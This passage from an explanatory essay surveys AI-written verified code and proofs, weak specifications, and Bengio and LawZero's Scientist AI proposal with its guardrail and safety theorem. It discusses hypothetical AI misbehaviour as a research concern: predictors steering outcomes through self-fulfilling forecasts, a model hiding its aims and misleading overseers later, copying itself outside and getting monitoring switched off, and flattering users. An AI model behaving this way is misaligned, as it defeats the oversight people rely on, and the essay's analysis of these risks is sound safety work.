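Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in routine steps, while a Lean author has to supply more of the argument. Verus, which checks programs in Rust, also makes the author handle details such as numbers too large for the space allotted to them. The tasks differed somewhat between languages, so the table doesn't compare the languages precisely. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about scores from different benchmarks.

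Those models are now old. On DafnyBench, an easier test in which the AI is given a program and adds what the checker needs to verify it, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 93% with a system that repeatedly repairs its work in response to the checker. Logical Intelligence claims on its *Aleph Prover* page to have scored 94% on 100 tasks from real software projects.

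Vero is a harder test because the AI has to build whole projects. Each of the 43 projects has several connected parts, and the agent has 90 minutes to write every function and prove every specification. GPT-5.5, on its highest setting, finished 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but Ye and colleagues count only complete projects, because any unproved specification could leave a bug undetected. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, with or without working code to start from. The agents struggled most with properties of a whole system, such as whether an output accounts for every relevant input.

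The gain in speed is still large. In a typical run, GPT-5.5 wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. Members of the seL4 team averaged about 8,000 lines of proof per person per year, so that much proof would have taken one of them about seven weeks. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, since the seL4 team was also designing a kernel and inventing its methods, and GPT-5.5 left a third of its projects unfinished. But even a tenth of that speed would change which software is worth verifying.

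Ye and colleagues also found a small loss of efficiency from making programs provable. In five cases, an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct.

### Machine-checked research mathematics

General models can now prove new mathematics in a form that a machine can check. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that such arguments were hard to verify without expert review. Six months later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that a new model, Astra, had solved or made substantial progress on ten well-known open problems. This time OpenAI also published a Lean proof for each result, and Quartz (2026) reported that none of the proofs contained "sorry", the keyword Lean uses as a placeholder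 for a missing proof.

According to OpenAI's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. This is a considerable change from 2024, when people had to translate the contest problems for AlphaProof. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for an earlier model.

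An expert still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. This usually takes far less work than checking the proof, because the statement is much shorter and uses terms that mathematicians have already defined. Most software has no such agreed definitions.

### World models written as code

The verifier in guaranteed safe AI also needs a world model that people can inspect, and davidad hoped that AI would write most of it. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tried this on ten board and card games, four of which they had invented. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and the records of five games between players who moved at random. Gemini had to write a Python program that listed the legal moves in any position, determined the result of each move and detected the end of the game.

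The team turned the game records into a series of small tests, such as whether the program predicted the next position correctly. They sent each failure back to the model, which revised the program until the program passed every test or the attempts ran out. A search program then used the finished rules to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

The opponent was the same Gemini model, choosing its moves directly. The combination of code and search matched or beat it in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, the combination played about as well as a search program that had the true rules. Some of its advantage over the direct player came from search, since the direct player had no simulator. The direct player also sometimes forfeited because it didn't produce a legal move in time. A 2026 model would presumably be better both at choosing moves directly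 and at writing the code.

This design fits Sutton's argument unusually well. Nobody wrote any strategy into the program, and if the rules are right, more computation brings its play closer to perfect. MuZero had the same advantage, but its model of each game was a neural network that people couldn't read. With this program, a person who sees an illegal move can find the faulty line of code and correct it.

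Gin rummy shows how the method can fail. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program still got at least a fifth of the test positions wrong, probably because the scoring has many stages. It beat the direct player only because that player was very weak.

Passing every test isn't enough either. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage of code and search in noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but found that accurate predictions on random games don't guarantee good play. If an important rule comes up in one random game in 200, a test of five games has only about a 2.5% chance of including it, so a program that gets the rule wrong will probably pass. The burst pipe missing from the model of the flooded tank was a similar omission. A hospital would be harder to model than a game because it has no complete rulebook for the AI to translate.

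### From a trained network to a program

A network can sometimes do a task that nobody has described in rules. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a small network for each task, then automatically converted what it had learned into Python. The networks were recurrent, so they read the input one item at a time and carried a list of numbers forward as memory.

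Binary addition is a simple example. The network reads one column of digits at a time, starting from the right, and has to remember whether to carry a 1. It may store this in dozens of numbers, but only two patterns matter: carry and no carry. The method looks for such patterns and gives each a whole number. It can then write out a table of what the network does with every combination of the two digits, $a$ and $b$, and the carry, $c$. The table has eight rows, and a search for short formulas that fit it finds

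$$\text{digit} = (a + b + c) \bmod 2, \qquad \text{new carry} = 1 \text{ if } a + b + c \ge 2, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

People can read these formulas, prove them correct and throw the network away. The method solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30.

Language models have become much better programmers since 2024, so when people can describe a task in words, there is less reason to train a network and then work out how it does the task. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers are closer to today's language models, but they take far more compute to run, and researchers had to explain each circuit by hand.

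### The sorting program that returns nothing

However good AI becomes at proofs, a proof can only show that a program meets its specification. Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the specification "the output is in order". Formally, for any two positions $i < j$ in the output,

$$\text{output}_i \le \text{output}_j$$

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and a valid proof of this takes one line. An empty list has no two positions to compare, so no pair can be in the wrong order.

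The obvious repairs leave other gaps. Here is what a useless program could still return for the list 3, 1, 2 as the specification gets stricter:

| The specification also requires | A permitted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | An empty list |
| The same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same length, and only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number exactly as often as in the input | 1, 2, 3 |

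Only the last version describes sorting. A program that meets it could still take a century to finish or send a copy of the list to a stranger, because the specification doesn't cover running time or secrecy.

Real specifications have similar faults. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the programs that had passed and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak. Another 15% were poor translations from other languages. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes a test on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 specifications for Lean programs. The company's system proved 160 of the specifications correct and 23 false, so about one in eight did not match its program.

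Programs can also pass verification at a high rate without useful specifications. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) repeated another group's method with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of tasks, Dafny accepted 99% of the programs, but about 95% of those made no formal claim about their result, and only 1.9% made a claim that referred to a separate specification. For the rest, Dafny had mostly confirmed that the code was well formed and would finish. The other group had never asked for more than this, but it means the 99% pass rate does not measure correctness.

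Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most likely explanation, though faulty tests or tools could account for some of the failures.

### How much is left for people to read?

A machine-checked proof can be long without weakening its guarantee, but its length makes it a poor explanation. An engineer who wants to know why a controller is safe will learn little from 200,000 lines of logic. Ye and colleagues found structure that might help. In the completed projects, almost three-quarters of the lines of proof belonged to intermediate results, and in nearly every project the agents had used at least one of them for several specifications. A reader could study the statements of those results and skip their proofs, as mathematicians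 often do.

People still have to read the specifications. Ye and colleagues reviewed all 2,705 of theirs by hand, about one for every 46 lines of the original projects. At that rate, a million lines of code would need about 22,000 specifications. If a specialist spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about two years of full-time work. Verifying the same code by hand at seL4's rate would take around 3,000 person-years. On these rough figures, AI could remove more than 99% of the human labour, which is a strong answer to Sutton.

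But ten minutes may not be enough, since specifications interact and a reviewer can easily miss what a list leaves out. AI can also help check specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked. This method would not have caught the flaw in the sorting example, because that specification is very easy to meet. AI is also still weak at writing specifications from scratch. In *VeriBench*, agents had to decide what to prove as well as prove it, and the best of the three scored 0.42 out of 1.

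Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. These tools should help most when reviewers know what they want, but they can't settle disagreements about what counts as harm.

### A verified program and the AI that wrote it

A proof about a program doesn't establish anything about the AI that wrote it. OpenAI published its model's account of how it reached each of the ten results, but that account may not match the computation inside the network. Astra's proofs are valid either way, but they don't help anyone predict what Astra will do with access to a company's email.

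For some jobs the AI's opacity doesn't matter, because people can switch it off once it has written the program. An opaque model could write a payroll system, a checker could confirm that the system met its specification, and the company would then run only that system. The payroll system would be understood by construction even though the model that wrote it was not. This works when the model can finish the job in advance. A company that uses a language model to answer letters needs the model every day, because nobody can write a program beforehand that deals sensibly with whatever customers send.

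To remove the opaque model from that job, someone would have to turn a broad language skill into readable code. Neither Michaud and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues did this, since Michaud's tasks were small algorithms and each of Gao's circuits explained one narrow behaviour.

Size alone would make such a program hard to understand. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models. If the program needed only one line per feature, a person reading 200 lines an hour full time would take 75 years to finish it, and the program would also need code for how the features affect one another. AI could write the program and perhaps summarise it, but readers would depend on the summary. They could ask for a proof that the summary was accurate, but only if someone could specify what makes a summary of a language skill accurate.

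## Can a predictor be trained to have no goals of its own?

AI models can now write programs and proofs that people can check, but the models themselves remain opaque. The network at the centre of Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, would be opaque too. Its designers would instead understand the training incentive in advance, and they hope this incentive will give the network no reason to mislead anyone.

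*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025) set out the proposal. One suggested use was to help people develop more capable AI without relying on agents to do the research. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gave a formal argument for the system's safety.

### Where unwanted goals come from

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that when companies train chatbots to please users, they are in effect training them to "care" about the consequences of their own outputs. A model that scores better when users like its answers may learn to flatter them, and to influence people in subtler ways. Bengio and colleagues see the training text as a second source of goals, because a network that learns to imitate people may also pick up human drives, such as the wish to survive.

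*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning what a system can do in the world. LawZero wants as much intelligence as possible with little goal-directedness and few affordances. A detective can predict a burglar's next move without wanting to steal, and LawZero thinks a network could likewise predict actions without wanting to take them.

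### Claims and facts

Before training, software would turn every source into statements that are either true or false. For example, "Hello!" would become "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" The software would then tag direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as claims, with their authors and dates. When the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the system learns only that the society wrote this. It has to estimate separately the probability that the Earth is doing so.

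The tags let a user ask either what people would say about a subject or what is true, two questions that an ordinary language model tends to conflate. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio called this step a "truthification pipeline".

No finished version of this predictor exists. Bengio and colleagues only list requirements for the tagging step, such as treating doubtful material as a claim. Somebody still has to write software that can process much of the internet and reliably tell a measurement from a report of one. Developers would also have to train the network from scratch, because existing language models have already learned from untagged text.

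### A false claim that a hundred people repeat

The trained network, called the Predictor, takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ is true if $x$ is. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a set of starting assumptions. Each hypothesis's posterior is its starting probability, called its prior, multiplied by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescaled so that the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

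Suppose a hundred bloggers write that a herb lowers blood pressure, and the data also include the measurements from a trial in which it had no effect. The bloggers may each have looked into the matter separately, or they may all have copied one person. Someone who looks into it reports that the herb works 90% of the time if it does work, and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The trial had a 5% chance of finding no effect if the herb works and a 95% chance if it doesn't. The four combinations start out equally likely, and all the numbers are invented:

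| Does the herb work? | Where the bloggers got the claim | Chance that all 100 agree | Chance of the trial result | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Copied it | 0.9 | 0.05 | 9% |
| No | Copied it | 0.5 | 0.95 | 91% |
| Yes | Separate research | 0.00003 | 0.05 | under 0.001% |
| No | Separate research | practically 0 | 0.95 | practically 0 |

The system therefore gives the herb only a 9% chance of working, although every blogger recommends it. A hundred separate investigations would rarely all agree, so the bloggers' agreement is evidence of copying, and a hundred copies provide no more evidence than one original. Even without the trial, the system would put the chance at only 64%.

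A real problem has too many possible hypotheses to list. A second trained model, the Explainer, would propose a few hidden causes that might account for the data, and the Predictor would estimate their probabilities. Whenever somebody claims something, the Explainer has to include the truth of the claim among the candidates. The system can then average over the candidates to answer further questions. For example, the chance that a second trial of the same kind finds a benefit is

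$$0.09 \times 0.95 + 0.91 \times 0.05 \approx 0.13$$

The result depends heavily on the Explainer's proposals. If the Explainer had never proposed copying, only the last two rows would remain, and the odds that the herb works would be more than $10^{24}$ to 1. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as a source of truth, but a bad set of proposals can still produce a wrong answer with very high confidence.

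The posterior is called honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, not on the effects they might have, though an honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues' central requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the Predictor for what its answers cause once people use them. This rules out learning from users' ratings, as well as training several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts had the best effects. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, as long as training scores those forecasts only by how close they are to the posterior. Developers can also add real consequences they later observe to the data for a new training run.

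Rewarding accuracy alone would not prevent a predictor from having goals, because some forecasts are self-fulfilling. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with the published forecast influencing the next move. Whenever the predictor forecasts a chance of moving up from 25% to 75%, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor with the goal of getting the number to 5 could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. All its forecasts would be accurate, and the number would hover around 5.

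Consequence invariance excludes this kind of steering by using symmetry. If nothing in the prior or the past distinguishes up from down, a predictor with no preference should behave the same way when someone swaps them. Let $q(z)$ be the forecast for a step up when the number is at $z$. Then

$$q(z) = 1 - q(-z)$$

At zero this gives $q(0) = 1 - q(0)$, so the forecast must be 50%. The predictor that aims for 5 gives a forecast of 75% at zero, which breaks the rule. Bengio and colleagues admit that a predictor pulling the number towards zero would pass, since its behaviour is symmetric about zero.

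When several forecasts would come true, the scaffold around the Predictor uses rules that people can audit to choose one. It might pick the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

A newly initialised network almost certainly breaks the symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues require symmetry only of the training process. Such a process is no more likely to produce a predictor that steers towards 5 than one that steers towards −5, but it could still produce either by chance.

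The requirement also restricts the people who train the Predictor. A company that released a new version every year and went back to an older one whenever customers complained would be selecting for pleasing answers, even if each training run was faultless.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

The Predictor has no stake in preventing harm either, so the scaffold has to do that. Designers first specify a harmful event. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely that event is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the system stays silent. It then compares the two on a scale called log-odds:

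$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The guardrail withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm would rise by at least a threshold $\alpha$. Suppose harm has a probability of 0.001 if the system stays silent and 0.01 if it answers. The log-odds rise from −6.9 to −4.6, an increase of 2.3, so a threshold of 1 blocks the answer. Here are two more cases with the same threshold:

| Harm if silent | Harm if answered | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
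|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | Withhold |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | Release |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | Release |

The last row shows a weakness in the guardrail. The answer there raises the probability of harm by ten percentage points, far more than the answer in the first row, but the guardrail releases it because the odds less than double. Designers would need a stricter threshold for situations that are already dangerous, and a different rule wherever withholding an answer is risky, such as when a doctor is waiting for advice in an emergency.

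Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5, the guardrail releases all ten, and together they can raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the total increase over the whole period of use. The rule for single answers doesn't guarantee that the system stays within this limit, so designers have to check compliance separately or assume it.

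### The most worrying plausible theory

The guardrail uses a single probability of harm, averaged over all the theories the Predictor considers plausible. If the Predictor gives the correct theory little weight, this average may be much too low. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had looked for a stricter check in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which they offered as a possible verifier for guaranteed safe AI.

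They rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least some fraction $\beta$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory above it. The system then uses the highest risk that any listed theory predicts. With $\beta = 0.02$, it might face a choice like this:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
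| A | 70% | 0% | Yes |
| B | 24% | 1% | Yes |
| C | 5% | 30% | Yes |
| D | 1% | 100% | No |

The average risk is 2.7%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action. The stricter check uses the 30% risk under theory C and would block it.

This check comes with a guarantee if the true theory is among those considered, with prior probability $\pi$. Like the risk score for the flooded tank, one divided by the true theory's posterior never rises on average. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta\pi$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\delta\pi$, the true theory then stays on the list, and the real risk never exceeds the highest risk on the list.

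In the example, this gives 90% confidence only if the true theory had a prior above 20%. If the true theory were one of a million equally likely ones, $\beta$ would have to be less than one ten-millionth. The list would then be so long that some theory on it would probably predict disaster whatever the system did.

The team tested this trade-off on a simulated row of ten slot machines that exploded if they paid out too much. The player could make up to 25 plays and had to learn which of 1,024 payout rules applied. With a very small $\beta$, the guardrail blocked almost every play. With $\beta$ close to 1, it allowed so many that the machines often exploded. A guardrail that simply averaged over the theories prevented all explosions when its limit was strict enough. But a limit that sounds strict may still be too loose, since a 10% chance of an explosion on every play would mean a 93% chance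 of at least one in 25 plays.

The guardrail in the 2026 design also averages, with some allowance for error, so the 2024 guarantee doesn't carry over to it. The guarantee also fails if the true theory isn't among those considered. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a set of notes on the 2024 work, treats this as a problem for further research.

### The safety theorem

With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior. Real training stops before that point, and Bengio and colleagues ask how likely the resulting imperfect predictor is to be dangerous. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the limit set for the whole period.

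Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that take many steps, such as copying the system to an outside server and persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. To cause such a harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the risk repeatedly and in a coordinated way. They argue that very few randomly initialised networks would make exactly those mistakes, and that training would not favour those few because it does not reward the mistakes.

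The theorem turns this into a formula. It groups predictors by loss, the measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then at every stage of training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the risk is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the limit would be 100%, making the theorem useless. The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that $C$ is finite and leaves the sizes of $C$ and $R$ open. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly, and that they have not formally shown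 $R$ to be small for any specific harm.

LawZero calls the work "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI" in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its press release for the paper. The paper is more careful. It uses "theorem" only for results that follow by deduction, and labels its less certain steps as claims or assumptions.

The theorem also covers much less than the everyday meaning of "safe". It measures danger by the posterior, so it gives no protection against a hazard the data don't reveal. It assumes nobody has rigged the prior or the data. Bengio and colleagues exclude from its scope scattered honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile prompts, several Predictors interacting, and agents built on top of the Predictor. Designers also have to define the harmful event, and Bengio and colleagues say a definition good enough to withstand a powerful optimiser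 would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

To show how rare dangerous predictors might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, the chatbot might need 100 harmful messages to each of them, and the Predictor would have to pass all 10,000. If 1% of predictors with a given loss made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be

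$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

A neural network's errors are not independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has failed to learn that a certain kind of encouragement harms vulnerable people. That predictor might pass all 10,000 messages, so the share of dangerous predictors would be about one in a thousand. Shared errors were also the weak point of voting in the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

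Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the calculation is only an illustration. That is correct, but without independence there is much less reason to expect $R$ to be tiny. In their appendix, they give a more general geometric argument and concede that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors happen to lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

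Ignorance alone can have the same effect as a coordinated plan. A predictor that has learned nothing about the chatbot's influence gives the same probability of harm whether or not a message goes out. The log-odds don't rise, so the guardrail passes every message. Bengio and colleagues require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, which should give ignorant predictors a higher loss. But the theorem takes $R$ from the worst group, including groups with a high loss, where ignorant predictors may be typical. The theorem might therefore provide little information about the early stages of training. Developers could wait until the loss was low before using the Predictor, but they would then need separate evidence that dangerous predictors are rare at that loss.

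### Do the tags fix what the words mean?

Outside mathematics and experimental science, nearly all the training data would be claims. The Predictor would seldom see a statement about politics or friendship tagged as a fact, so it may not learn what that tag means for such statements. It might take "this policy reduces crime" to mean "experts would say that this policy reduces crime". The two are usually both true or both false, but they differ in the cases where people most need a truthful answer.

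Neurosymbolic hybrids have the same problem when they learn to read 2s as 3s and still get the right sums. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to avoid this problem because one fact can explain many observations. If a drug works, that helps explain the trial results, the doctors' reports and the patients' comments in several languages. They think a distorted meaning would usually fit all of that evidence less well. They describe this as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether the Predictor's answers change when someone rephrases or translates a question. The assumption is plausible for drugs, but less so for subjects on which most people are wrong in the same way.

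Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper contains a case that more data can't settle. Under one theory, a variable means "harm has occurred", and under another it means "somebody recorded harm". As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data. If the recording ever fails, the data will favour the wrong theory. The stricter check from 2024 can help because it can keep both theories on its list. If tampering with the records counts as harm under one of them, the system can refuse the first attempt, whereas a guardrail that averages over the theories gives that one only its share of the weight.

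*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critic's forum post about the earlier proposal, raises a related worry. It's hard to train such a model without human writing, but a model trained on human writing might go back to playing human characters, including malicious ones. The tags are meant to prevent this by making the model treat a villain's speech as evidence about the villain. Nobody has yet shown that a network trained on tagged text treats it that way.

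The same critic doubts that a system can learn what causes what without acting, because a correlation doesn't show which of two things causes the other. A reader replied that some causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic's claim is also too strong, because a system can learn from experiments that other people have carried out, as in the herb trial. But somebody still has to choose and run those experiments, and if the data don't contain the right one, the Predictor can only report uncertainty.

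The critic also points out that a truthful answer can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might reply with a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail would block that answer only if the Predictor identified the danger and the designers' definition of harm covered it.

### Knowledge that stays hidden

A network may contain information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose the Predictor's inner layers encode the fact that a laboratory's alarm is faulty, but its answer about the risk of a leak doesn't reflect this. Nobody could tell from the answer that anything was missing.

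The Explainer is meant to help because it has to put its reasons into sentences. The Predictor gives each sentence a probability, those probabilities are used to produce the final answer, and training penalises them if they are inconsistent. The reasons therefore contribute to the answer rather than being added afterwards. But the Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and some of what a network learns may be impossible to put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves the problem.

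Bengio argues that this is enough for safety. He says people can trust the system when it is highly confident, and that it may withhold knowledge but won't lie. For a guardrail, though, withholding knowledge can be just as bad as lying. If the Predictor gives the same vague estimate of harm for answering and for staying silent, the log-odds don't rise and the guardrail lets the answer through.

The most serious possibility, which Nate Soares feared, is that training produces a process inside the network with an aim of its own. Such a process might predict accurately throughout training and mislead people only later, when it could gain from doing so. Training would never penalise it, because it would have made no mistakes. The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which would make a long plan harder to carry out. Otherwise, Bengio and colleagues rely on the theorem. They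 argue that the process would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect training to arrive at only by accident.

"By accident" may be too optimistic. To predict what a chess player or a general will do, a network has to learn something about planning, so good prediction might bring some of the machinery of an agent with it. The network wouldn't necessarily use that machinery for itself. But this is a reason to doubt that accuracy and danger are unrelated, and $C$ is small only if they are nearly unrelated.

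Nobody can read a predictor's weights well enough to tell whether it has goals of its own. Its designers would know that training had offered no reward for misleading answers, but not how the network arrived at its answers.

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with a trained Predictor. They suggest training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them.

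## Can a predictor without goals compete with AI agents?

Even a perfectly honest predictor would protect few people if everyone preferred AI agents. Bengio's network would answer questions, but companies increasingly want AI that carries out tasks itself, such as fixing software or booking flights. Bengio accepts this point and now also wants to turn the predictor into an agent.

### Why agents tend to beat tools

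In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that general AI could work like Google Maps. Such an AI, which he called a tool, would calculate which action best served some purpose and show the result to a person. An agent would also carry out the action. Karnofsky thought a tool would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be more useful and more intelligent than tools. A tool has to wait for someone to act on its answers. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a job takes, a faster AI can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most $1/h$. So if a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the system's speed.

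People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern reports that by about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

Agents should learn faster too, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which an alloy cracks, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Each test shows only whether a sample cracked at one temperature. A learner that picks its own tests can start in the middle and halve the range each time, so it needs only ten tests ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). A learner that gets results for random temperatures needs about 2,000 of them to do as well on average.

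Bengio has a good answer to this example. A predictor that gives accurate probabilities can also show which experiment would be most informative. If it thinks a sample will crack with probability $p$, the test will yield on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. A test whose result is a coin toss yields 1 bit, and a test whose result is 99% certain yields only 0.08. A scaffold that always chose the test with the highest $H$ would start in the middle and find the answer in ten tests, just as the agent did. The guardrail could reject any experiment that looked dangerous. The whole system would then be an agent of sorts, but with a goal written in code that people can read.

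Gwern also counts many smaller choices as a kind of agency, such as which part of an input to focus on or how long to compute. Consequence invariance doesn't seem to forbid most of these, because a network can learn to make them while predicting past data. Transformers already learn what to focus on this way. Consequence invariance does conflict with learning from the effects of the system's own actions.

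### What reinforcement learning adds

That conflict matters more now than it did in 2016, because companies have come to rely on reinforcement learning. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said that a year or two earlier AI models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page. Developers needed a lot of extra training to turn that knowledge into useful action.

For example, a developer can have a model write programs and reward it for the ones that work. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of training by requiring consequence invariance. The Predictor can see a program together with its output and learn to predict one from the other, but it never gets a reward for making something work.

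Repeated attempts can make up for some of the loss. Suppose a model without reinforcement learning writes a correct program one time in 20, and reinforcement learning would raise this to nine times in ten. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts is correct is $1 - 0.95^n$, which reaches 90% after 45 attempts. To match the second model, the first would need about 45 times as much computing power per program and a reliable way to pick out the correct one. Programmers can do this by running tests, but a doctor can't choose among 45 treatments by trying them all on the same patient.

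Published trends give only a rough idea of how much capability is at stake. On Epoch AI's index, non-reasoning models gain 6 points a year and the leading models gain 14, so non-reasoning models take two years to gain what the leaders gain in about ten months. If both started level, non-reasoning models would be 14 months behind after two years, and the lag would keep growing by seven months a year.

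This probably overstates how much performance developers lose by avoiding reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also use more computing power on each answer, as Scientist AI would, and developers may no longer put their best work into non-reasoning models. A proper measurement would compare the same model trained with and without reinforcement learning, at the same total cost.

Prediction still matters a good deal. According to thezvi in *AI #197* (December 2026), OpenAI recently published a record of how well its base models, the networks before this further training, predict text, and suggested using it as a measure of progress.

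### Bengio's replies

Bengio dislikes reinforcement learning so much that he once took a slide reading only "Reinforcement learning is evil" to a meeting of its researchers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in April 2026, he argued that Scientist AI could do without it and still keep up with AI agents. LawZero would use the same kinds of network, raw data and gradient descent as everyone else, changing only the training objective and how the data is presented. It could also adopt other researchers' inventions, such as a better memory for AI models. Bengio therefore doesn't expect training to cost much more.

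The Predictor would learn practical skills from records of what agents did and what happened next. Any agent's records would help, including records of failure, since a failed attempt to book a flight also shows what a click leads to. But some agent has to explore first to produce these records. If the best ones come from rivals' agents, the Predictor will mostly learn skills that its rivals already have.

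LawZero could instead repeatedly collect records from its own system and retrain on them. That begins to resemble reinforcement learning, although the training would reward the Predictor for forecasting the result of a click rather than for getting the flight. Gwern observes that networks can learn to behave like agents just by predicting records of behaviour, so the Predictor may still learn some agency without being rewarded for achieving goals.

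Bengio also expects the search for causes to help the Predictor in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model learns from a city's records that ice-cream sales predict drownings. If the city bans ice cream, the model will wrongly forecast fewer drownings. A model that had learned that hot weather causes both would not make this mistake. Bengio says there is good evidence that models which use causal structure generalise better, but LawZero has yet to show that its training method produces such a model.

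Nearly everything he says about capability is an expectation:

| Bengio's claim | Status in the interview |
|---|---|
| Training will cost about as much as for an ordinary model | Expected |
| The Predictor can learn to act from other agents' records | Expected |
| Causal explanations will help it in new situations | Expected, with support from research on other models |
| Structured reasoning may make it more capable than ordinary models | Expected |
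| Most open-weight models lose benchmark scores after a little fine-tuning on anything | Found in LawZero's experiments |

(Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download and modify. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further.)

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique, predicts that Bengio's team will always trail laboratories that let their AI explore. A commenter on the post calls a system that only combines what people have written a "knowledge indexing AI" and not a scientist. That description seems fair for a Predictor that only answers questions, but less so for one whose scaffold chooses experiments.

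### A guardrail for other companies' agents

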